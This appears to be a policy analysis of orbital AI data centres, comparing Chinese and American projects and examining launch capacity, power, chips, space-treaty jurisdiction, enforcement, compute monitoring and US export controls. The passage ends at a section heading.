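The first 12 Three-Body satellites together perform five quadrillion operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the GPU on Starcloud's test satellite, performs about one quadrillion per second with 16-bit numbers and about two quadrillion with 8-bit numbers. The 12 satellites therefore equal about five H100s, or two to three if Zhejiang Lab counted 8-bit operations. Their reported total is lower than 12 times the maximum for one satellite, which would be 8.9 quadrillion, perhaps because not every satellite has the same computer. Even the higher total would match only about nine H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis has more than 220,000 GPUs.

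Chenguang-1 has more computing power than those 12 satellites combined. Its rating of 25 quadrillion operations per second is for 4-bit numbers, which makes the figure higher than an 8-bit rating would be, but at 8 bits the satellite still matches about six H100s. Nvidia rates its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at about 3,600 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. If the version for SpaceX's AI1 satellite performs as well, one AI1 would have as much computing power as about 144 satellites like Chenguang-1.

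Some of the final targets are modest too. Three-Body is to reach 1,000 peta-operations per second on completion, according to China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025). That is equivalent to at most 1,000 H100s, while data centres in Beijing alone supplied 82,000 by mid-2026.

### Processing data where satellites collect it

Zhejiang Lab's engineers want to solve the problem of getting satellite data to the ground. Li Chao, the constellation's chief engineer, says in *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* that a satellite that photographs the Earth can produce 100 terabytes of data a day. Ground stations can receive data only while the satellite is overhead. With one hour of contact a day, the satellite would have to send 220 Gb/s to deliver everything. Li says users can make effective use of less than 10 per cent of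 the data from most satellites.

A computer in orbit can discard cloudy pictures and send down only a fire's location or a short weather forecast. It does not need a gigawatt of power. Because it saves hours in an emergency, it can be worthwhile even where computing in orbit costs several times as much as on the ground.

Better laser links would weaken this case. At 100 Gb/s, a satellite could send its 100 terabytes through a relay network in a little over two hours, and a data centre on the ground could process them more cheaply. Tasks that are urgent or have no relay available would still benefit from computing in orbit.

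SpaceX wants to move general AI work into orbit, including requests unrelated to satellites. That work has to compete with ground data centres on cost. A count of American and Chinese satellites therefore compares two different products. China could lead in processing satellite images without becoming more competitive in frontier AI.

China may also gain exports. The Chinese company STAR.VISION has sold a 20-satellite computing network to Oman Lens. *Chinese Space Ventures Accelerate Global Expansion with Record Satellite Export* (2026) calls the deal China's largest commercial satellite export contract so far.

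### The Chinese plans for large models

Three of the Chinese projects aim at the same market as SpaceX. *Beijing Institute to Build China's First Space Computing Center* (Tang, 2025) reports that Zhang Shancong, the director of the Astro-future Institute, says its docked modules would train and run very large language models. The institute's target for 2030 is 400,000 peta-operations per second, equivalent to up to 400,000 H100 chips, but Chenguang-1 supplies well under a ten-thousandth of that.

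ADA's 400 training satellites are meant to provide about a million peta-operations per second in total, or 2,500 each. That is about 70 per cent of the computing power of a Vera Rubin rack at 4-bit precision, and more than that of a whole rack at the higher precision developers usually use for training. ADA's 2025 satellites each provide less than one peta-operation per second. The company has not said which chip it would use to achieve this more than 3,000-fold increase.

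Orient Space Computing wants to charge for inference by the token, as AI companies on the ground do. Dong Chaofeng, a manager at its partner Biren, a Chinese GPU maker, is much more cautious. He says that most computers in orbit still work alone and that clusters will take two to three years. 胡 (2026) reports in *上海要把吉瓦级算力搬上太空，“明珠星座”瞄准近地轨道算力网* that Dong sees no point in trying to run a trillion-parameter model in space within three years. His caution is more convincing because Biren would profit from selling chips to such projects.

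### Power

China added more than 500 GW of generating capacity in 2025 and the United States just over 50 GW, according to the two countries' energy agencies. Much of it was solar and wind, which on average deliver only a fraction of their rated power, but the gap between the two countries is still very large. In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX launches 4 GW of orbital computing in 2031. Solar farms on the ground, averaging 25 per cent of their rated power, would need 16 GW of capacity to supply as much electricity. China added that much capacity about every eleven days in 2025.

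American companies have had chips they could not switch on. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company lacked powered buildings for some of its GPUs. Orbital data centres would solve this problem because each satellite has its own power supply.

The relief would come late, however, because the United States needs the power now and Forethought expects little computing in orbit before 2030. In a year when chips are scarcer than power, orbital data centres would not ease the shortage in the United States either.

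Liu Jingjing, the chief executive of Orient Space Computing, draws the same contrast between the two countries, telling 胡 that the United States is turning to orbit because it is short of energy, while China's data centres can still meet demand on the ground. Liu described the Pearl Constellation as mainly a strategic project. Although Liu is selling orbital computing, these remarks imply that customers do not need it yet.

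Other Chinese supporters cite energy. Cheng Bin of Tsinghua University told 北京日报 that ground data centres face limits on power and cooling and compete with people for land and water. Jiang (2026), in *China launches space computing hub as SpaceX gears up for historic IPO*, describes a new institute in Beijing as part of an effort to bypass energy bottlenecks. These limits are real in a crowded city such as Beijing, but China has also been building data centres for years in its western provinces, which have land and plenty of wind and sun.

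### Chips and idle data centres

Chinese media estimated in early 2025 that up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built AI computing capacity stood idle. Local governments and investors had rushed to build data centres, often in the wrong places or with chips that developers did not want. With that much capacity unused, China would have little reason to build more in orbit.

That estimate is almost two years old, and demand has grown. 北京日报 reported in July 2026 that AI companies in the capital faced a considerable shortage of computing power, even though Beijing had added 22,000 peta-operations per second in six months. Both reports can be true, because a developer who needs thousands of modern chips in one place cannot use small clusters of older ones in several provinces. Modern chips are scarce in either case, and US export controls restrict how many China can buy.

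Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make enough advanced AI chips to fill the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and some independent estimates were several times higher. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Anthropic alone rents about 325,000 GPUs from SpaceX, most of them more powerful than Huawei's chips.

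China's less efficient chips would be a bigger disadvantage in orbit than on the ground. SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that Huawei's largest AI system used 2.3 times as much power per calculation as Nvidia's equivalent. On the ground, China can make up for this with cheap electricity. A satellite using the less efficient chips would need 2.3 times the solar panels and radiators to do the same work, and a rocket would have to lift them.

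China's planners accept this drawback because they want a supply chain of their own. The Pearl and Nebula projects are planned to use only domestic technology. The Chinese company Hygon will supply Nebula's chips, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils New Space Computing Network Project in Hefei*. Chinese manufacturers can already supply enough chips for image processing, which needs only a few per satellite.

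### Rockets and solar panels

China has no rocket comparable to Starship. Xinhua's *Chinese Lijian-2 rocket launches new group of satellites* (2026) reports that the new Lijian-2, from the commercial company CAS Space, can carry 8 tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit at 500 km and has flown twice. At 41 kg per kilowatt, launching one gigawatt of data centres would take about 5,100 Lijian-2 flights or 270 Starship flights. China made roughly 90 orbital launches in 2025. CAS Space's 18 launches to date have carried a little over 27 tonnes in total, less than a fifth of the load that SpaceX plans for a single Starship.

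China is developing reusable rockets. LandSpace's Zhuque-3 and the state's Long March 12A both reached orbit on their first flights in December 2025, but both boosters crashed during landing attempts. In September 2026 Dong still listed reusable rockets among the technologies that orbital computing has to wait for. China's planned counterpart to Starship, the Long March 9, is not due until the 2030s.

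Computing satellites also have to compete with internet constellations for China's available launches. The Lijian-2 flight in November carried 18 satellites for the Qianfan internet constellation. Yang Haoliang, the rocket's chief designer, said that such constellations are now in intensive deployment and need frequent, cheap launches (Deng, 2026, *Chinese private rocket launches 18 satellites, boosting low-orbit internet constellation*).

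China's greatest advantage is manufacturing, which could make the satellites cheap. Chinese companies already dominate solar panel production. CGTN reported that a SpaceX team visited Chinese solar manufacturers, including JinkoSolar, in February 2026. If China's factories could build satellites at the $5 per watt that Forethought's favourable scenario requires, and its rockets became reusable in the early 2030s, China could quickly add data centres in orbit.

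For large AI models today, orbital data centres would therefore relieve the American limit but not the Chinese one. American companies would benefit only once they have more chips than they can power on the ground and Starship flies cheaply. China's limit could also change, because China is spending heavily to improve both its chips and its rockets. If that happens, an American lead in orbital computing would depend on SpaceX's head start of a few years.

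### What American policy contributes

President Trump has issued two executive orders relevant to orbital computing, though neither sets a target for it. In August 2025 he made it US policy to increase commercial launches substantially by 2030. He told the transportation secretary to speed up launch licensing and to shorten or eliminate environmental reviews where the law allows. He also asked the commerce secretary for a simpler way to authorise new kinds of space activity that existing rules do not clearly cover.

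The December 2025 order deals mostly with the Moon, security and nuclear power in space. It also calls for at least $50 billion of additional investment in American space markets by 2028, more frequent launches and American leadership in the use of radio spectrum.

The FCC has pursued similar aims. In October 2025 it proposed to replace its satellite licensing rules with a faster system, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, has linked the reform to American leadership in the space economy. The Starmind licence and the decision to exempt space operations from environmental review both fit this approach, and an operator can now get permission for a million satellites in ten months.

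Faster launch licensing is the most useful part of this policy for orbital computing, which would need far more Starship launches than the current limit allows. Federal agencies can raise that limit, but they cannot make the rocket reusable or the satellites cheap. The policy also weakens one argument for putting data centres in orbit, since a government that can speed up launch permits can try to do the same for power stations and grid connections.

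China's government is more directly involved. State-controlled or state-influenced banks have offered credit, city governments sponsor projects, and CASC has included orbital computing in its plans to 2030. This spreads the money over many technical approaches, but it has also produced eight overlapping projects, at least five of which plan hundreds of satellites or a gigawatt of capacity. Most of these projects will probably merge or remain small.

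### Whether the first to arrive secures orbits and spectrum

Supporters in both countries of a rapid build-up argue that whoever arrives first will secure the best orbits and radio frequencies. This argument is much stronger for frequencies than for orbits, but orbital data centres need few frequencies.

States register their satellite plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio spectrum. A state that files later must generally keep its satellites from interfering with those of earlier filers. The ITU does not reserve altitudes in low orbit or regulate lasers, which would carry nearly all the data of Starmind and of most Chinese projects.

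China filed for about 200,000 satellites at the beginning of 2026, according to a CGTN article about space computing. The filing is a request for frequencies and does not show that the satellites would be data centres. The FCC files on behalf of American companies, and in 2019 it submitted plans for 30,000 additional Starlink satellites.

Filing costs little compared with building satellites, so the number of satellites in a filing is poor evidence of what an operator intends to build. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021, and almost none have been built. The ITU therefore sets deadlines for large constellations in the main satellite internet bands. An operator must have a first satellite working within seven years of the filing, 10 per cent of the fleet within nine, half within twelve and all of it within fourteen. The FCC's schedule for Starmind follows the same steps.

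An operator that misses an ITU deadline keeps a smaller claim. If it misses the 10 per cent deadline, for example, it may keep ten times the number of satellites it has launched. To preserve its whole filing, China would need about 20,000 satellites in orbit by around 2035. Launching them on Lijian-2, which carries 18 per flight, would take more than 1,100 launches.

Having satellites in an orbit counts for more than having the paperwork for it. Dawn-dusk orbits are scarce, and the American and Chinese plans for them overlap. Orbital Chenguang wants to build at 700 to 800 km, while SpaceX's sample layout places some of its most crowded orbits between 707 and 744 km. Chenguang-1 is already flying in a dawn-dusk orbit above 700 km. SpaceX has no Starmind satellites there and needs a further FCC decision before it can send any.

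The two systems could share the region if their operators told each other where their satellites were going. Satellites in the same plane travel in the same direction, so they approach each other slowly. But a one-gigawatt Chinese system would need about 2.5 square kilometres of solar panels, divided among 16 spacecraft that could not dodge quickly. Cooperation has also been poor. In December 2025 SpaceX's Michael Nicolls said that a satellite from a CAS Space launch had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and that nobody had shared its planned path. CAS Space replied that the encounter happened almost two days after its rocket released the satellite.

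Operators who arrived after the first large fleet would have to plan around its thousands of satellites or choose a less convenient altitude. The first fleet's owner would hold its position only by continually replacing its satellites, which last five years. At SpaceX's planned density, that would mean launching more than 2,000 a year for each of its crowded orbits.

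## Which state's law applies in orbit and what that state can enforce

The state that registers an orbital data centre keeps jurisdiction over it in space, and other states can regulate its operator, ground stations and customers. But no treaty obliges the registering state to control what the computers do, and other states have few ways to make it do so.

Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026) argue in *In orbit* that operators in space are still subject to regulation, and the treaties support them. In JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), the AI governance advocate Vishal Sharma instead calls orbital computers "Legal Ghost Ships" that no subpoena can reach. LaRivee and Petit (2026) warn in *In space, everyone can hear you stream* that the skies could become "a tax haven for data". Holm (2026) reports a more modest complaint from experts in *Stora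 utmaningar för datacenter i rymden*, that states lack common laws for such data centres.

### What the space treaties require

The basic rules come from the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967), which the United States, Russia, China and all other major space powers have joined.

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no state may claim any part of outer space, so a state does not gain authority over a satellite just because the satellite passes over its territory. National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) describes a scenario in which China and Russia apply their laws to a satellite whenever it crosses their territory. They would have little legal basis for this, because a state's sovereignty over its airspace does not extend into orbit. The treaty does not define where space begins, but most proposals put the boundary at around 100 km, far below any orbital data centre.

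Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. It requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for private activities. Sharma takes the appropriate state to be the launching state, but the treaty does not define the term. Governments usually go by where the company is incorporated or where it runs its operations, so more than one state may qualify. For SpaceX, the appropriate state is the United States under any of these readings.

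The duty to supervise exists only to make companies comply with the treaty. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and requires states to respect each other's interests in space, but it has no rules on AI or personal data. The United States could arguably meet its obligations without asking what SpaceX's satellites compute.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that has entered a satellite in its register, called the state of registry, retains "jurisdiction and control" over it. On the ground, states mostly regulate data centres under the territorial principle, which covers whatever is inside their borders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, contrasts this with the nationality principle, under which a state can regulate its own companies abroad. In orbit, registration replaces territory as a basis for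 jurisdiction, and the nationality principle applies as it does on Earth.

Under a second treaty, the *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, only a launching state can register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, they must choose one together. The state of registry then tells the United Nations when and where the satellite was launched, what orbit it is in and what its "general function" is. An entry such as "AI computing" would probably be enough. The UN register helps other governments find out who is responsible for a satellite, but not what specific work it does.

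### Who pays for damage

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes launching states liable for damage, and the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) sets out the details. A launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft even if nobody was at fault. It must pay for damage to another state's satellite only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. When several states launch a satellite together, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

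Governments bring these claims on behalf of their companies and citizens. If the two states do not settle within a year, either can call for a three-member commission, whose decision is binding only if both have agreed to that. According to Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention (1972)*, states have formally invoked the convention once, after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978.

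Fault in orbit can be very hard to prove. Foley Hoag's *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* (2026) describes a near miss between a Starlink satellite and Aeolus, a European Space Agency satellite. The operators had no agreed rule on which satellite should move or how high the risk had to be before one did.

A customer of an orbital data centre is much more likely to lose data or service than to suffer physical damage. The convention covers death, injury and loss of or damage to property, and Lupi and de Sá e Frade consider it poorly suited to data breaches and outages. Customers will have to rely on contracts and insurance. Liability gives a launching state a financial reason to check that a satellite is safe before launch, but no comparable reason to check which AI models the satellite will train.

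### One request under four legal systems

Suppose a Brazilian company sends its customers' data to a US-registered satellite through a ground station in Chile. An AI model on the satellite analyses the data, and the results go to users in Portugal. At least four authorities could regulate part of this process.

| Authority | What it can regulate | How it can enforce its rules | What it cannot do |
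|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The satellite and its American operator | Licence conditions, fines and court orders | Free the operator from Brazilian or European law |
| Brazil | The customer, the use of its data and services sold in Brazil | Fines, a ban on the service, freezing the operator's local assets | Command or inspect the satellite |
| Chile | The ground station and its use of radio | Inspecting or closing the station | Stop the operator from using a station elsewhere |
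| European Union | AI results and data services supplied to users in Europe | Fines and exclusion from the market | Command or inspect the satellite |

The United States has the strongest position because it has authority over both the satellite and the company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can obtain data from a service provider even if it stores the data abroad, and the law firm Foley Hoag expects this to include data stored in orbit. The act applies to providers under US jurisdiction, so the operator's ties to the country matter more than the launch site, although Foley Hoag suggests that launching from US territory is enough to bring an operator under the act. Sharma's claim about subpoenas fails for the same reason, since a court would address its order to the operator, which can retrieve the data.

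Brazil was able to put pressure on Starlink, a foreign satellite operator, without authority over its satellites, because the company had money, customers and a licence in the country. In August 2024 a judge of Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to secure fines against X, another company that Elon Musk controls. When the court also ordered internet providers to block X, Starlink at first refused and then complied.

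The European Union can act on the results of computing in orbit. Its AI Act applies to some providers outside the Union if people use their systems' output inside it. The proposed EU Space Act could go further. Under Article 27 of the draft, as Lupi and de Sá e Frade describe it, companies that first process data from space could supply it in the Union only if the satellites that generated it are in a Union register. It is uncertain whether lawmakers will keep this rule and whether it covers an AI model's answers. If both happen, SpaceX would have to register its satellites with the Union to serve Europeans from orbit.

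The operator in this example is subject to the laws of several jurisdictions, and these can conflict. An American court might order the operator to hand over data that Brazilian or European data protection law forbids it to disclose. Cloud companies already face such conflicts on Earth.

Longer chains of satellites would make it harder to work out which laws apply. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) points out that data from one country may cross links between satellites registered in several other states. LaRivee and Petit imagine a company with Gulf investors that routes data through Starlink and a Chinese network under a secret contract. Each satellite would still have a state of registry and each company a home state, but a regulator might struggle to find out which satellites had handled the data.

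LaRivee and Petit also ask whether such data would belong to SpaceX, to its investors or to the states beneath the orbit. Investors do not come to own a customer's data by buying shares, nor do states because a satellite passes over them. The space treaties do not settle who owns the data, but contracts and national laws already settle this for data centres on the ground.

### Flags of convenience

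Shipowners often register their vessels in countries such as Panama or Liberia, with which they have little other connection, to get lower taxes and lighter rules. Satellite operators might do the same. In a paper featured on Legal Theory Blog (*Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres*, 2026), Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London warns of "orbital regulatory arbitrage", where the choice of registry determines which law governs data, wherever the users live.

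If the satellite in the example were registered in a small state with no rules on AI, the United States would lose its jurisdiction as state of registry. It could still regulate the operator as an American company, and Article VI would still require it to supervise the operator's activities. Brazil, Chile and the European Union would keep all their powers, which never depended on the registry. To gain much from the change, the operator would also have to move its headquarters and staff, and it would still need customers and ground stations somewhere.

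The registration rules are a further obstacle. The small state would have to be a launching state to register the data centre, and a Starship flight from Texas or Florida would make the United States one too, so the two would have to agree on which of them registers it. This may not be difficult in practice. The United States usually lets the owner's state register foreign satellites, and the small state could argue that it procured the launch because a company based there paid for it. A state that has not joined the Registration Convention is not bound by its rules.

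Liability is a stronger deterrent. A state that registers a ship does not normally pay for the damage the ship causes, but a launching state can be liable for all the damage from a satellite that falls on a city. A careful state would require the operator to carry insurance, but a state that did not might be unable to pay. If the satellite was launched from American soil, the victims could then claim the full amount from the United States, which is also a launching state. The United States therefore has its own reason to keep satellites launched from its territory off weak registers.

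Small states already file for radio frequencies on behalf of companies planning large satellite constellations, a step that comes before the satellites are registered. Rwanda did so in 2021 for a company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. The filing did not put any satellite on a Rwandan register, but it shows that such arrangements are possible.

States could compete for registrations without weakening their rules. Foley Hoag suggests that a state could attract operators by promising to pursue their claims after collisions, as some states do for ships under their flags.

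Ali proposes that a state should register only satellites with which it has a "genuine link". The law of the sea has contained this requirement for decades, yet flags of convenience are common because states have never agreed on what the link must be or what happens when it is missing. It is also unclear whether the principle applies in space, a question Schmidt-Tedd and Mick raise in *Artículo VIII*, a legal commentary on that article of the treaty. A workable rule for satellites would need a clear test, such as where the people who control them work.

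An American company currently has little reason to look for a more permissive state. The US government quickly granted SpaceX its Starmind licence and attached no conditions on AI.

### When a satellite is sold in orbit

The registration convention has no rules for the sale of a satellite already in space. A state cannot become a launching state after the launch. If an American company sold a satellite to a buyer whose country had no part in launching it, the United States would remain the state of registry and remain liable for damage, but the buyer's state would have power over the people who send commands to the satellite.

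Hermida (2003) reports that critics count sales of satellites in orbit among the convention's weaknesses, but argues that states can solve the problem by interpreting the existing text, without amending it. Practice partly supports this view. In 2003 the Netherlands told the United Nations that it was not a launching state for several satellites that a Dutch company had acquired in orbit, but that it accepted responsibility for their operation. If the seller's and buyer's countries both took part in the launch, they can agree to move the satellite from one register to the other.

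The American government can also intervene before a sale, because the buyer or seller would need the FCC's approval to transfer the radio licence. US export rules may apply as well.

If a foreign investor bought shares in the operator rather than its satellites, the registry would not change. Gulf investors reportedly bought $15 billion to $17 billion of SpaceX shares in its flotation, and LaRivee and Petit want the US committee that screens foreign investment to examine space companies more closely. A minority stake gives a foreign state no jurisdiction over the satellites, but if the state held a controlling stake, it could influence the operator without this appearing in the registry.

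### What a state can enforce

Sharma is right that a court cannot seize a computer in orbit, so governments have to enforce their laws through the people, companies and equipment on the ground.

The quickest way for a state to enforce its law is to order the operator to act. The operator can switch off a satellite's computer, delete data or block a customer by sending a command. SpaceX regularly updates the software of its Starlink satellites in orbit, although National Law Review claims that operators cannot easily update or override satellites after launch. An order works only if the operator has staff, money or customers within the state's reach.

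A government can limit the size of a satellite fleet by refusing launch licences. Refusal does not stop satellites that are already working, but satellites that last five years need constant replacement. If a government blocked all launches for an operator whose satellites were evenly spread in age, the fleet would shrink by about a fifth of its original size each year. By contrast, a ground data centre could keep running for decades with new chips, even if its owner lost the right to build more centres.

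Radio licences give a state less control over a system like Starmind, which would send its ordinary traffic by laser, but the FCC can still attach conditions to them. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission, and it later agreed to pay $900,000. The FCC could penalise Swarm for a launch from India because Swarm was an American company. A payment of that size would matter little to SpaceX, but delays to its licences could do it more harm.

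Opponents also use licensing to apply pressure. Udinmwen (2026), in *Environmental politics could reshape the future of orbital data centers*, reports that environmental groups asked US regulators to halt approvals for more than a million satellites. Because the FCC exempts space operations from environmental review, these groups can only challenge launch permits or go to court.

Ground stations tie even a network of laser-linked satellites to particular countries. The Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit* emphasises that orbital computing depends on these stations and on launch sites. A country that closed its stations could make the service slower or unavailable on its own territory, but a network like Starlink would send the rest of its traffic elsewhere. Controls on the supply of chips take effect before launch, because they can stop an operator from buying the hardware. Such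 controls depend on the export rules of the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them.

### The gap in American regulation

The United States has all of these powers over SpaceX, but no agency is responsible for deciding what orbital data centres may compute. Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers* explains that the US licenses launches, radio use and Earth observation, but has no specific rules for newer activities such as AI data centres in orbit. Officials generally assume that the rules for an activity on the ground also apply to its equivalent in space, though many of those rules would be hard to enforce there.

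Tokos blames poor coordination among federal agencies. The FCC, the Federal Aviation Administration, the Federal Trade Commission, NASA and the White House science office all play a part, as does the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which protects the government's own satellite systems. Tokos contrasts this arrangement with the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 and argues that companies exploit the gaps between agencies. The Starmind licence supports part of this argument, because neither the FCC nor the Federal Aviation Administration has to examine the AI work.

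Tokos's proposed joint task force would help agencies share information, but it could not give them powers that Congress has withheld. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Leaders of the House science committee have since questioned the FCC's authority over safety in space, according to the Disruptive Competition Project. An agency that tried to regulate AI training through a radio licence would probably face a similar challenge.

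The Disruptive Competition Project, run by a technology trade association, wants Congress to name a single regulator for new space activities and forbid flags of convenience. It also wants the law to extend rules that apply on the ground to orbit where practicable, and to let the regulator make exceptions elsewhere. The industry would benefit from those exceptions, but a statute would still close the gap more reliably than a task force because it would settle which agency is in charge.

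Governments can avoid much of this difficulty by regulating the AI developer instead of the data centre. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model on the European market poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, wherever that training took place. Rules that depend on a building, such as local permits or site inspections, no longer work if the data centre is in orbit.

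### Whether orbit makes oversight easier or harder

Internet Policy Review's *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* argues that moving data centres into orbit weakens oversight because policymakers' power to regulate, like local protest, is limited to Earth. Communities that now block a data centre would lose their say, and so would the governments that might have hosted it.

Orbital projects depend on a few federal agencies and, for some years, perhaps on SpaceX alone. A government that wanted to limit AI training could then deal with one launch company and a handful of launch sites. Forethought warns that developers could exploit unclear jurisdiction in space, but this dependence could make them easier to control. CircleID's *Can Orbiting Data Centers Solve Terrestrial Deal Breakers?* lists regulation among the problems that could delay orbital computing for years.

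Putting data centres in orbit would make them easier for the United States to control, and would do the same for China with its own satellites, because each government can stop launches and give orders to the operators. Other states would lose the power that comes with hosting a data centre. They could still fine companies or ban services in their own markets, but they could not stop a developer that sold nothing in those markets from training a model on an American satellite.

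The American advantage also depends on whether the government wants to use it. A later administration could be stricter than the present one, as Forethought points out, but the first satellites might already be in orbit by then.

Concentration also makes AI developers harder to monitor. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* cites earlier proposals to use data centre operators as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. An operator could, for example, report a customer whose training run exceeds a legal limit. This works best if the operator and the developer are separate companies. SpaceX would launch the data centres, operate them and sometimes develop the AI that runs on them, so the government would have one company to regulate and no independent company to check its reports.

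### What outsiders can see

A large satellite is very hard to hide. Radar and telescopes track its orbit, and cameras on other satellites can photograph its solar panels. The area of the panels gives a rough estimate of the satellite's power. By Forethought's figures, SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellite produces 50,400 watts from 257 square metres of panels, or 196 watts per square metre.

If an observer measured a satellite's solar panels at 70 metres long, roughly the length Szondy gives for a Starmind satellite, and 8.5 metres wide, their area would be 595 square metres. At 200 watts per square metre, they would supply about 119 kilowatts, almost exactly the average power of SpaceX's AI1 computer. The observer could conclude that the satellite has enough power for about 72 of Nvidia's latest GPUs, and a thousand such satellites for about 72,000.

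The estimate could be wrong by half or more. Forethought's figure of 196 watts is based on cells that convert 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity. Panels of the same size with 30 per cent cells would supply about 175 kilowatts, while panels with 20 per cent cells would supply only 78 kilowatts after five years of wear at 8 per cent a year. The size of the radiators can be used to check the estimate, and an infrared telescope might show from their temperature how heavily the computer is being used.

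Power also limits how fast satellites can train models. Van Berkel's figures imply that a satellite as powerful as one modern rack could perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. The table gives the shortest possible training times, assuming the satellites exchange data as well as racks on the ground do.

| Size of training run | 1 satellite | 100 satellites | 8,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
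| 10²⁵ operations (the EU's threshold) | 15 months | 4.6 days | 83 minutes |
| 10²⁷ operations | 127 years | 15 months | 5.8 days |

A government could use such figures to rule out a very large secret training run on a small fleet, but not a run just above the European threshold, which a single satellite could complete within its lifetime.

Outsiders cannot see whether a satellite is training a model or running a finished one. A tight formation like the one Google proposes would suggest training, as would steady power use with little traffic to the ground, since demand for inference rises and falls with users' activity. Neither sign is reliable, particularly if developers use methods such as DiLoCo that need little communication between machines. An operator could also put AI chips on a satellite that it registers for communications. Lupi and de Sá e Frade report that SpaceX planned to test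 computers on Starlink V3 hardware in 2026.

The *Outer Space Treaty* gives states no right to inspect another state's data centre in orbit. Article XII opens stations and vehicles to visits by other states, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Article XI requires states to share information about their activities in space "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves them ample room to refuse.

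Data centres on the ground are also hard to inspect, and their chips can be harder to count than a satellite's. Outsiders cannot see the workload of a ground data centre, and the host government can refuse to admit foreign inspectors. A developer can also add chips to an existing building without any visible change. A satellite cannot gain chips after launch unless somebody services it in orbit, so an inspector who counted them in the factory would know the maximum it could have.

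### Proposals for monitoring

National Law Review proposes that operators register the capabilities, training data and purposes of their AI systems with an international body before launch, much as aircraft makers obtain certification. It also proposes remote attestation, which would replace some of an inspector's on-site checks. The chip would measure the software it loads and sign the result with a secret key stored in the hardware. A regulator on the ground could then compare the signed measurement with the one expected from the approved software.

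Attestation could show that a satellite was running an approved program, if nobody had extracted the key or tampered with the chip. It would not by itself show what data the program was using or how large the training run was. Enforcing a limit on training would also require the approved software to count operations and identify which satellites were working on the same model.

Sharma wants international law to require a similar device in every satellite, an "observer" built into the hardware that proves compliance with privacy laws. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* suggests that the software that assigns work to satellites should first check legal restrictions, such as which countries the data may enter and which operators may handle it. Logs that reveal tampering would then record where the data went. Both proposals concern data more than AI training, but a regulator could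 use the same logs to see which satellites had worked together and for how long.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has a simpler proposal. It wants operators to publish how many satellites they have, their orbits, the radio spectrum they use and the ground stations they depend on. Governments could check most of this independently. If operators also published the number and type of chips on each satellite, other states could compare those figures with the size of its panels.

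Rival states would find a limit on AI training much harder to verify than a limit on the number of satellites. The United States and China can each count the other's satellites without permission, as they do with missile silos. To verify what the satellites are computing, each would have to trust attestation hardware that the other had built and launched, or inspect that hardware before launch without learning the chip's design.

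Attestation equipment has to be on board at launch, because nobody can install it later. National Law Review estimated in March 2026 that governments had 18 to 24 months to create rules before commercial interests and rivalry between states made agreement much harder. That period ends between September 2027 and March 2028, around the earliest date for SpaceX's first AI1 satellite. A later requirement would still reach the whole fleet within about five years, as operators replaced their satellites.

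## How export controls apply to chips and computing in orbit

US export controls apply mainly when hardware crosses a border. A company needs a licence to ship an advanced AI chip to China, but launching the same chip into orbit from Florida is not an export under US law. Once the chip is in orbit, nobody can smuggle it, and every customer uses it remotely. The rules that matter most are then those on selling spacecraft and on remote access to computing power. The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers foreign data centres on the ground but probably not satellites launched from the United States.

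### The controls on AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls. It rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls generally begin at a TPP of 4,800.

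Exporters need a licence to send such chips to China and dozens of other countries. The controls also cover many chips made in foreign factories, because those factories use American technology. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reaffirmed the rule in May 2026, but let data centre operators acting in good faith keep using the chips they had.

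The controls allow some exports under licence. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to users in the United States. They also require the recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

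### Launching a chip and selling a satellite

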